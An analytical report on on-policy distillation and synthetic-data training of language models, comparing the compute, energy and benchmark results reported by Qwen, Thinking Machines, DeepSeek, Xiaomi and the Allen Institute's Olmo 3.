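| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU-hours | not published | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on every test with a tenth of the GPU-hours. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* cites the rise in pass@64 as evidence that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. This evidence is weak, because the rise on each year's AIME amounts to one more problem solved out of 30.

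On-policy distillation uses more compute per token than RLVR. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes about 16 billion operations to generate, 64 billion to score and 48 billion for the update, or 128 billion in total. RLVR on the same student takes about 80 billion per token by the 10N rule. To save compute overall, on-policy distillation must have reached its result with far fewer tokens, as one would expect if each attempt receives thousands of scores instead of one.

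The 1,800 GPU-hours exclude the teacher's training, for which Qwen published no figure. For scale, DeepSeek's cost table for R1 lists 147,000 GPU-hours, excluding the base model. Qwen saves about 16,000 GPU-hours for each student it distils instead of training with reinforcement learning. If the teacher had taken as many GPU-hours as R1, Qwen would have had to distil ten students of this size to save more than it spent on the teacher. For a single student, training the teacher and distilling would together have taken over eight times as many GPU-hours as reinforcement learning. However, Qwen also released its teachers as products, so it would have trained them anyway.

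### What Thinking Machines counted

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce Qwen's result with public models and data. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on traces for 400,000 prompts from the OpenThoughts project, and the model then scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70 per cent.

For comparison, the company estimated how much more fine-tuning on traces would have achieved the same. It extended the trend from its earlier runs and arrived at about 2 million prompts, but did not carry out that run. It counted operations instead of GPU-hours:

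| | AIME 2024 | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start, 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning on 2 million prompts (extrapolated) | about 70% | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The claimed savings of 9 to 30 times come from the last two rows. If the traces already exist, fine-tuning takes only the student's 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, which is 9 times the total for on-policy distillation. If the developer has to generate them, the ratio is 30. The company also gives a ratio of 18 in GPU-hours with existing traces, on the grounds that scoring runs in parallel and takes little chip time.

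These ratios exclude the compute for the start that both methods share. The operation count for the larger fine-tuning run is four times that for the start, so it seems to cover only the additional 1.6 million prompts. Including the start for both methods reduces the saving from 9-fold to about 3.4-fold, and from 30-fold to about 4.4-fold.

The ratios do not come from a reinforcement learning run either. To compare with reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab cites Qwen's 17,920 GPU-hours and judges them similar to the compute needed for fine-tuning on 2 million prompts. This is doubtful, because the fine-tuning's 1.5 × 10²¹ operations would take only 1,200 to 2,800 GPU-hours on H100s at 15 to 35 per cent utilisation. Unless Qwen's chips were much slower, its reinforcement learning took far more compute than the extrapolated fine-tuning would have.

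In a separate experiment, the company ran reinforcement learning itself, training Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems for 70 steps. It then used the resulting model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model, which matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, so the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute.

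The compute used to train the teacher is known here, because the reinforcement learning run produced the teacher. With that compute included, the first distilled student took 1 to 2 per cent more than reinforcement learning alone, so distillation saved nothing for that student. The company's explanation for why distillation added so little is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which a second model can then learn without repeating the search. In another of its experiments, a student came close to the teacher's AIME score after training on only one maths problem, which it attempted 5,120 times with the teacher scoring each attempt.

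The teacher in on-policy distillation can be an earlier version of the student, so no separate teacher has to be trained. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18 to 36 per cent but lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79 per cent. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83 per cent and raised the score on company questions to 41 per cent.

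### When a better teacher doesn't help

A student can learn nothing from a teacher with higher scores. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with two teachers: DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and JustRL, a version of the student that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The larger teacher scored slightly higher on maths, but the student learned nothing from it. With JustRL as teacher, the student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap between them.

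DeepSeek had trained both of its models on the same traces, so the larger one had probably learned much the same way of reasoning and only carried it out more reliably. A reversed experiment, with JustRL as the student, supports this. When the teacher was JustRL's own earlier version, JustRL lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model scored higher than JustRL. On-policy distillation moves a student towards the teacher's way of reasoning, whether or not that is an improvement.

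The method can also fail when the two models reason too differently. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the two models' most likely next tokens at points in the student's own text. The overlap between these sets of tokens rose from about 72 to 91 per cent in successful runs but hardly changed in failed ones. A student gives almost no probability to a way of reasoning it has never seen, so it rarely writes the tokens that the teacher would reward.

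The remedy is to start with trace distillation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before starting on-policy distillation. The model learned more steadily than a copy that skipped the fine-tuning, and it ended with higher scores. Qwen and Thinking Machines also started with trace distillation. When a student doesn't already reason like its teacher, the method's total compute should therefore include the fine-tuning, and the savings of 3.4 and 4.4 times are fairer figures for the whole process than 9 and 30.

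On-policy distillation works less well on long attempts, even with a suitable teacher. In the experiments with JustRL, limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens per attempt worked best, while training with 10,000 or 15,000 became unstable in its later stages. This is probably because the student's text drifts away from anything the teacher would have written. Li and colleagues had the teacher take over from the student partway through an attempt. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. This could make the method less useful for AI agents, whose tasks often run much longer.

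On-policy distillation also tends to stop improving sooner than reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that distillation scores rose quickly and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning improved more slowly but for longer. Distillation scores fell when the teacher and student came from different model families. Sampling more attempts per problem didn't help distillation, which suggests that the limit comes from copying the teacher rather than from noisy scores.

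Wang and colleagues got better results by using the teacher's probabilities within reinforcement learning. Success still depends on an answer check, and the probabilities only determine how much credit each token in a successful attempt gets. With a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the average maths score from 46.3 to 59.0 per cent, compared with 56.0 for on-policy distillation.

A variation lets a weaker model teach a stronger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the student on the change in a small model's probabilities between the start and end of its reinforcement learning, rather than on the probabilities themselves. This improved students with 4 and 7 billion parameters that already scored higher than the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. A developer without a stronger teacher could then do the compute-intensive search on a small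 model, though someone still has to supply the compute for it.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

Another way to avoid running a large teacher is to use the student as its own teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) calls this on-policy self-distillation. The student is given only the problem, while a copy of it is also given a correct solution. The copy then scores the student's attempt token by token, and having the solution helps it judge the attempt more accurately.

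With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, self-distillation beat reinforcement learning on three maths tests after the same number of steps. Self-distillation used attempts of at most 1,024 tokens, while reinforcement learning used up to 16,000. Within 100 steps, more than half of the reinforcement learning batches had no variation in reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that the method can harm models that already write long reasoning traces. They trained five such models and gave them up to 38,912 tokens per answer in the tests. The scores are average percentages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025:

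| Model | Before | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

The largest loss is 6.4 points, or 17 per cent of the starting score, and the smallest is under one point. Access to the solution seems to be the cause. Ordinary on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 39.2 per cent, but the student fell to 35.0 per cent when Qwen3-8B was also given the solution. All of these runs used the same limit of 4,096 tokens per training attempt, so short training attempts can't explain the difference.

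An informed teacher already has the answer, so it has little need for self-correction and can penalize it in the student. In one attempt that ended in the right answer, the teacher gave the student's "but" a score of −12.7, although the word began a useful second look. After training with an informed teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. The OpenThoughts experiments had already shown how much a small model depends on such self-correction. Kaur and colleagues caution that they haven't proved that the loss of self-correction is what lowers the model's scores.

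The two sets of results are compatible. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the self-distilled models did as well as the originals or better, because they had learned to be brief. They did worse only when the limit was higher. Qwen3-4B also kept its score when the researchers switched off its long reasoning during training, and a teacher that saw only the final answer hurt performance less than one that saw the full solution.

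### Sampling that has to keep up with training

In on-policy distillation, as in RLVR, the student changes at every step, and the new version has to generate the next batch. The sampling machines therefore have to keep receiving new weights, unlike machines that generate a fixed set of traces.

This is a modest burden for a small student. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 13 seconds. By comparison, *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports 868 seconds per step for ordinary on-policy distillation on two of Nvidia's B200 chips, most of it spent generating the student's text. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters at one byte each, would need about nine minutes per transfer over the same connection. Thinking Machines' operation counts imply about 8 million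 tokens per step, so the text going the other way would take up only some tens of megabytes.

Waiting is a bigger problem than bandwidth. If sampling and training strictly alternate, the chips reserved for one sit idle during the other. The two can overlap if developers train on text from a slightly older version of the student. *AsyncOPD* (2026) reports that this raised training throughput by 1.6 to 3.8 times at similar accuracy. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) split the chips into one group for generating and another for training, and roughly doubled throughput for self-distillation. The sampling machines still need new weights at intervals, but they don't have to wait for every update.

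The teacher's scoring is easier to move to other machines because its weights never change. But scoring finished text, like reading a user's prompt, depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth, so a chip designed mainly for generation would suit the student's sampling better than the teacher's scoring.

### Lightning OPD: scoring everything in advance

*Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) goes further and removes the need for new weights altogether. After the initial fine-tuning, the student writes one attempt at each problem. The teacher scores each attempt once, and the software stores the teacher's probability for each token. Training then runs on this fixed set, so the student writes no new text and the teacher can be switched off. The software still recalculates the student's probabilities, because they change with each update.

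Strictly speaking, the training is no longer on-policy after the first update, because the text comes from an earlier version of the student. The method still works because the student changes little. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter student, the updated student's probability for a token averaged about 94 per cent of the original's, and most of the improvement came within 50 steps.

For Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-32B as teacher, the costs and AIME 2024 scores were:

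| | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| After initial fine-tuning | not included | 63.7% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 120 | 68.5% |
| Lightning OPD | 30 | 69.9% |

The last two scores differ by less than half a problem out of 30, so the methods are about equal. Of the 30 GPU-hours, the student's sampling took 10, the teacher's scoring 4 and the training 16. The teacher needed four times as many operations per token as the student but took less than half the time, because it could process all the tokens of an attempt in parallel. Sampling and scoring, which took nearly half of the GPU-hours, were inference that a separate serving cluster could have done after receiving the student's weights once.

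Doing the work in stages also saves memory. When the student and teacher had 30 billion parameters each, standard on-policy distillation didn't fit on a machine with eight H100s. Lightning OPD fit on the same machine and raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 66.8 to 71.0 per cent.

As with Thinking Machines' figures, the 30 GPU-hours exclude the initial fine-tuning. The fine-tuning settings Wu and colleagues list imply up to 6.3 billion training tokens and about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, which would take roughly 280 GPU-hours on H100s at 30 per cent utilisation. The fourfold saving applies only to the last stage, which uses the least compute. With fine-tuning included, the whole process takes about 310 GPU-hours instead of 400, before adding the compute used to generate the teacher's traces.

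The shortcut also restricts the choice of teacher, because the same model should write the initial traces and score the student's attempts. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter student on traces from Qwen3-32B but used QwQ-32B for scoring, AIME 2024 scores fell by 6.8 points with Lightning OPD and 3.7 points with standard on-policy distillation. Developers who download ready-made traces may therefore need to generate new ones with the model that will do the scoring.

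## Frontier developers training new models on the output of their own older ones

Most of the student models described so far learned from a stronger teacher. The developer of the leading model has no such teacher, so it can use only its own earlier models or copies of the new one that it has trained further in a single subject. Several developers of large open-weight models have published accounts of how they do this, and these give some evidence on whether training on sampled text can improve the strongest models or only helps weaker ones catch up.

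### DeepSeek-V3 and an early version of R1

DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, but V3 also learned from R1. Before releasing V3 as a finished chat model in December 2024, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on data derived from an internal version of R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), R1's answers were accurate but often too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek put an expert model between the two. For each domain, such as maths or programming, it took three steps:

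1. It fine-tuned the expert on two answers to each problem. One was an ordinary answer, and the other came from R1 and followed an instruction to reflect and verify.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on the expert for hundreds of steps, until the expert used R1's habits without needing the instruction.
3. It sampled answers from the expert, selected good ones by rejection sampling, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them.

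DeepSeek tested this data by training one version of an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, on it and another on short worked answers. On LiveCodeBench, the new data raised the score from 31.1 to 37.4 per cent and made answers only 9 per cent longer, so the gain required little extra inference. On MATH-500, the score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent, but answers nearly doubled in length, so part of the gain came from the model learning to work longer on each question.

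V3 gained only part of R1's reasoning ability. On AIME 2024, it scored well above the other models DeepSeek tested that don't use long reasoning, but only about half as high as R1. DeepSeek had accepted some loss of accuracy in exchange for shorter answers.

### Many specialists, one general model

A year later, DeepSeek was applying the idea much more widely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes specialist models for maths, programming, logic, writing, general questions and three kinds of agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. DeepSeek trained all the specialists from the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, then used them to generate the training data for one general model. DeepSeek reports that models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning on all the domains together removed the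 difference.

DeepSeek's post-training budget exceeded 10 per cent of its pre-training cost. The GPU-hours that DeepSeek's cost table lists for R1 are about 5.5 per cent of those it used to pre-train V3.

In January 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi gave a name to a variant in which the specialists write no data. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the general model attempts problems from every domain, and the software sends each attempt to the matching specialist for token-by-token scoring. Xiaomi used it for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores before and after, in per cent. "Itself" means that no specialist was better than the starting model, which then served as its own teacher:

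| | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.9 | itself | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | itself | 54.1 |
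| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | itself | 86.2 |

Xiaomi claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. That is nearly true for maths and programming, where the teachers came from reinforcement learning. In maths the student sometimes beat its teacher, but by at most about half a problem out of 30. On BrowseComp, where the best teacher came from fine-tuning, the student gained only about a third of the teacher's advantage.

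Other developers soon adopted the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that more than ten specialists taught the general model this way, replacing the joint reinforcement learning used in V3.2. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a model with 250 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of recent models, adds Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten teachers, and GLM-5, which used earlier versions of itself to recover skills that had faded during later training. It also notes that the teachers are usually the same size as the student, so a developer can use the method without first building a larger model.

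### What the merging adds

To compare this method with the alternatives, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, trained specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering from one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They then tried several ways to combine the three. Their summary score is 0 for the starting model and 1 for the specialists, averaged over the domains:

| Way of combining | Score |
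|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.937 |
| One round of reinforcement learning on all domains | 0.882 |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes together | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.328 |

The distilled model's lead over joint reinforcement learning is modest, and the joint model did better on two of the five tests. Distillation also didn't save any sampling overall. The student neared its teachers' level in instruction following and software engineering after 25,000 to 30,000 attempts per domain, whereas joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000. But training the three specialists had already taken about 500,000 attempts, roughly as many as all of joint training. The practical advantage is that separate teams can train specialists at the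 same time, and a failed run sets back only one specialist.

None of these methods produced a model better than the specialists on average. The specialists gained the new ability through reinforcement learning, and distillation then combined it in one model. Distillation can still help the strongest developers, but most of the progress in these pipelines comes from the specialists' own attempts and the checks on those attempts.

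Most of this work is inference, and some of it could run outside a training cluster. Ma and colleagues ran each teacher as a separate service that scored attempts while the student was still generating others, so scoring added almost nothing to the running time. DeepSeek generates attempts on chips that more urgent jobs can reclaim at any time. Its software logs every token as the model produces it, so an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped. Restarting interrupted attempts would bias the training data toward short ones, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. The general model's weights still have to reach the sampling machines throughout the run.

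### How a model could teach a better successor

This channel can arguably raise the frontier because a model that reasons at length, makes many attempts and checks them will outperform its own single quick answer. Training the next model on the results improves that model's quick answers, and it can then improve on those with the same extra effort.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes two ways of training new models on older models' output. In the more modest one, reasoning models write large amounts of high-quality text for pre-training, which helps if good human text is running short. They might generate many proofs or programs and keep the ones that work, or write essays, edit them over several rounds and keep only the best.

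About 5 per cent of the data in one late stage of MiMo-V2-Flash's pre-training was synthetic reasoning. That stage covered 4 trillion tokens, so the synthetic share was about 200 billion, nearly 50 times as many as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Generating them at the speed of DeepSeek's live service would take about 30,000 GPU-hours if every token were distinct and none were discarded. Pre-training MiMo would take about 2 million GPU-hours, by the 6N rule and at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3.

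Ord's more ambitious version repeats the cycle many times, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. In each cycle, the network played 25,000 games against itself using a tree search, then learned from the moves the search chose and the results of the games. Ord recounts that within 36 hours the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games.

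By then, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. The network alone, without search, was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Training therefore gave the network only part of the strength that search added, but that was enough to make the next search much stronger.

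The writer Gwern Branwen applied similar reasoning to OpenAI's models in a January 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reproduced. Branwen argued that the main use of a reasoning model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. Whenever o1 solves a problem, a developer can cut out the dead ends and train o3 on the clean solution. The OpenThoughts experiments suggest some caution about removing the dead ends, since small student models did far worse when the traces contained no self-correction.

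Ord does not assume that repeating the cycle will work for language models. It might level off quickly, need ever larger models, or take too long per round. Ma and colleagues tried a small-scale second round, in which they trained new maths and instruction-following specialists from the merged model and distilled them again. This raised the summary score from 0.937 to 0.986. In those two domains, the second round of reinforcement learning added only about a seventh as much as the first. Xiaomi describes such a self-reinforcing cycle as a benefit of its method, but its table covers only one round.

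DeepSeek's more recent work uses older models to write the problems as well as the answers. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek trained a model to construct tasks and rewarded it for tasks that were difficult and free of errors. To make a programming task, one agent picks a starting point in a real software project and designs the work and the tests. A second agent sets up the environment and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several others attempt the task, an inspector looks for faults and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. DeepSeek used standard training methods and attributes essentially all the gains it observed in post-training to better synthetic data and environments.

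Of the documented cases, this is the closest to Ord's idea, because the models' own work makes the next round of training harder. It still relies on outside information, such as real code, tests of whether programs run, and records of where earlier models performed poorly for DeepSeek's staff and partners.

### The limits of imitation

The distillation scaling law found by Busbridge and colleagues seems to count against all this. It predicts a student's loss, or its average error in predicting text:

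L_S = L_T + G × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. G depends on the teacher's loss and on how it compares with the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training. As the student and its data grow, the second term shrinks to zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. With enough data, ordinary training always does at least as well as distillation, because the data contains more than the teacher learned from it.

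Distillation therefore saves compute only up to a certain training budget, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A large developer easily meets the second condition because it already sells access to its older models.

Busbridge and colleagues' distillation scaling law covers only students trained to copy a teacher's probabilities. It doesn't cover a developer that samples 100 solutions and trains on the one that passes a test, which is better than the teacher's usual output. Even in their experiments, some students outperformed weaker teachers.

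Busbridge and colleagues also found a capacity gap. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Ma and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced their maths specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model as the teacher. The student scored 51.6 per cent on AIME 2026, down from 65.3 with the specialist and 54.5 before any distillation. From the start, the outside teacher's probabilities were much further from the student's than the specialist's were. This favours leading developers, because the most suitable teachers are models related to the one they are already training.

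In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert likewise observes that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. Lambert is more sceptical about how much fine-tuning on a teacher's text now matters. This fine-tuning used to account for a larger share of a model's final performance, but developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

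### Work that is hard to check

Selecting good outputs is easy when a program can test them, but a program can't test an essay or a legal opinion in the same way. For these, developers usually have a language model grade each answer against a written list of criteria. DeepSeek-V4's specialist models grade their own answers, and DeepSeek trains their grading alongside their other skills. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human judgements.

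A model may well judge essays better than it writes them, in which case its grades contain useful information. But training on those grades also amplifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's drafts are good and the grader accepts 80 per cent of those. Another 5 per cent only look good, and the grader accepts all of them. If each new model reproduces the mix of drafts that the grader accepted, the ratio of misleading drafts to good ones rises by a quarter each round. It starts at one to four and exceeds two to one after ten rounds. Fresh human judgements can correct the grader, but they bring back some of the human work that the method was meant to save.

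MiMo's score on hard general prompts rose by 4.1 points, while its creative writing score fell by 3.9. Both tests are judged by a language model rather than an answer key. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5, adds a reward for the final result so that the student can outperform its teachers. It also uses a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), this limits drift on prompts where the other teachers would push the student toward unfamiliar behavior.

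### Losing the rare solutions

Repeated training on model output can also narrow what a model produces. Suppose one way of writing a proof appears in one of every 1,000 samples. If a developer draws 1,000 samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that none contains it, in which case a successor trained only on those samples has no example to learn from. Over many generations, models can lose many rare patterns this way.

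Keeping only answers that pass a check can speed this up. If a model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 45, the first will be twice as common among the accepted answers. If each new model copies the proportions in its predecessor's accepted answers, the second method will make up only 3 per cent of attempts after five rounds. This would do damage if only the second method could solve some hard problems, and it may partly explain why Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced the range of problems a model could solve.

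The most common reply is that developers can keep their original data. In comments under *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader cites a result published in *Nature* as evidence that later generations of models need human text to stay capable. Another answers that the decline doesn't seem to happen when developers add the generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. This is to be expected, because every round of training includes the human data again, so chance can't permanently remove its rare patterns.

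The published pipelines contain other safeguards. Ma and colleagues started their student from the general fine-tuned model rather than a specialist that reinforcement learning had already narrowed, and sent each problem to a different teacher according to its subject. In their main run, the spread of the student's choices among possible next tokens stayed roughly constant. In Solar Open 2's training, the spread shrank but didn't collapse. Both results come from a single round of training, so they don't show what would happen over ten.

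DeepSeek keeps much of the model-written text on the web out of its pre-training data. For V4, it filtered out mass-produced pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. For V4.1-Flash, it also removed text from weaker models, which it regards as hidden duplication because such text mostly rewords existing information. DeepSeek attributes its post-training gains to synthetic data, which is consistent with this filtering if the value of generated text lies in what a check or a stronger model has added to it.

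### What developers disclose

The best evidence for this practice comes from companies that were not in the lead. DeepSeek, for example, wrote in December 2025 that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening. It trained its specialist models by reinforcement learning, starting from its own base model, so the method doesn't require a stronger outside model. But that doesn't prove that the leading companies gain as much from it.

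Even the open developers disclose more about methods than about quantities. They name the domains and describe the training stages, and Xiaomi published its losses along with its gains. DeepSeek's figure of 10 per cent for V3.2 covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much went to the specialists' reinforcement learning, to generating their data, or to training the general model on it.

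Much less is public about closed models. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemini among the model families that have benefited from distillation during pre-training. According to Hugging Face, the software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer 2.5 by giving one copy of the model a hint about the desired behaviour and distilling that copy into another without the hint. Branwen's account of how OpenAI got from o1 to o3 is an outsider's inference.

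Ord worries that this secrecy could hide rapid progress. A company could repeat the cycle internally and release nothing until the end. The computing power would count towards the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once the company deploys the model.

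## Olmo 3: data generated on a separate supercomputer

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has published far more about its computing than other open developers. In late 2025 it released Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with their training data, code and intermediate versions. Each size comes as an Instruct model, which answers directly, and a Think model, which writes a reasoning trace first. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing time and energy used by the whole project, including failed experiments and the generation of training data.

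The institute trained the models on Nvidia H100s in Texas. It generated synthetic data on AMD MI250X chips in Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee:

| | GPU-hours | Chip | Energy | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | H100 | 1,947 MWh | 15.9% |
| Development | 6.85 million | H100 | about 8,300 MWh | 67.6% |
| Data generation | 4.87 million | half an MI250X | about 2,030 MWh | 16.5% |
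| Total | | | about 12,300 MWh | |

Development covers all work on the Texas cluster before the final runs, such as testing data mixtures and searching for good training settings. Its energy use is calculated from its 2,757 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, using Morrison and colleagues' figure of 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

### Why the hours mislead

Measured in hours, data generation took 3.3 times as much computing as all the final runs. Measured in energy, the two were about equal. An MI250X contains two processors in one package, and Morrison and colleagues count each of them as a GPU. Each drew about 200 watts on average, while an H100 doing equivalent work draws about 600. The energy for data generation is therefore:

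4.87 million hours × 200 W × 2.088 ≈ 2,030 MWh

The factor of 2.088 adds the electricity used by the rest of the data centre. It multiplies 1.74, for the other parts of the servers and network, by 1.2, for cooling and other losses in the building. The 1.2 comes from the operator of the Texas cluster and the 1.74 is a general estimate, so neither is specific to Frontier. If Frontier's overhead factor were 1.5, data generation would have used about 1,460 MWh, a quarter less than the final runs.

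The number of H100-hours these hours equal depends on the measure used. By the manufacturers' specifications, half an MI250X has about a fifth of an H100's peak arithmetic speed and half its memory bandwidth. The 4.87 million hours therefore equal about 0.9 million H100-hours if arithmetic speed limits the work, and 2.4 million if memory bandwidth does. Converting by power draw gives 1.6 million. Memory bandwidth usually limits generation, so the 0.9 million figure is probably the least accurate.

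The price of a finished model also leaves out most of this work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter Think model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the project's 8.34 million H100-hours would cost $16.7 million, not including computing time on Frontier.

### What the data was for

The institute used the generated text in the stages after pre-training. For supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.25 million examples, most with reasoning traces from other developers' models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote traces for maths, programming and following precise instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for chat, safety and several smaller subjects. For one set of programming problems, QwQ wrote up to 16 answers per problem, and the team kept those that passed automatic tests.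 The team also reused some existing traces. For the OpenThoughts maths problems, it generated new traces only where the originals had stopped before reaching an answer.

Other generated text went into *preference tuning*, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3-32B generated the better answer and Qwen3-0.6B, about a fiftieth of its size, generated the worse one.

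When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an early 7-billion-parameter version on only the better answer from each pair, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5 per cent. Preference tuning with the full pairs instead raised it to 72.9 per cent. The team suspects that Qwen3-32B's answers were weaker than the traces the model had already learned from. The model could still learn from the contrast between those answers and much worse ones. Its pass@k on AIME problems also rose, which means it could solve more problems, in addition to solving them more reliably.

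The team also used Frontier to help choose problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The 7-billion-parameter model attempted each problem eight times, and the team dropped problems that the model solved more than five times because they were too easy. These attempts used inference compute but did not become training text.

Generating the data on Frontier used roughly 2,030 MWh, far more than the training that followed. The final fine-tuning and preference-tuning runs for all the Olmo 3 models used about 30 MWh. A fairer comparison includes the development runs. If these used as much energy per hour as the final runs, fine-tuning and preference tuning used about 450 MWh in total, less than a quarter of the energy used for generation.

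Generating the finished datasets accounts for little of Frontier's work. The fine-tuning data for the 32-billion-parameter model contains about 22 billion tokens. During reinforcement learning, a model of QwQ's size generated text on the Texas cluster efficiently enough to produce all 22 billion tokens with about 100 MWh, a twentieth of the energy used on Frontier. DeepSeek used only 5,000 GPU-hours to create the fine-tuning data for R1. Preference pairs and problem filtering probably added some tens of billions of tokens at most. The remaining Frontier hours may have gone to rejected samples, datasets the team tried and dropped, and less efficient software on AMD's chips. Morrison and colleagues don't divide the hours among these uses, so the 4.87 million total is what one project used for generation and can't be taken as the amount a dataset of this size requires.

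The 7-billion-parameter Think model shows what each stage added. Scores are percentages, and the last row gives the energy of each stage's final run:

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
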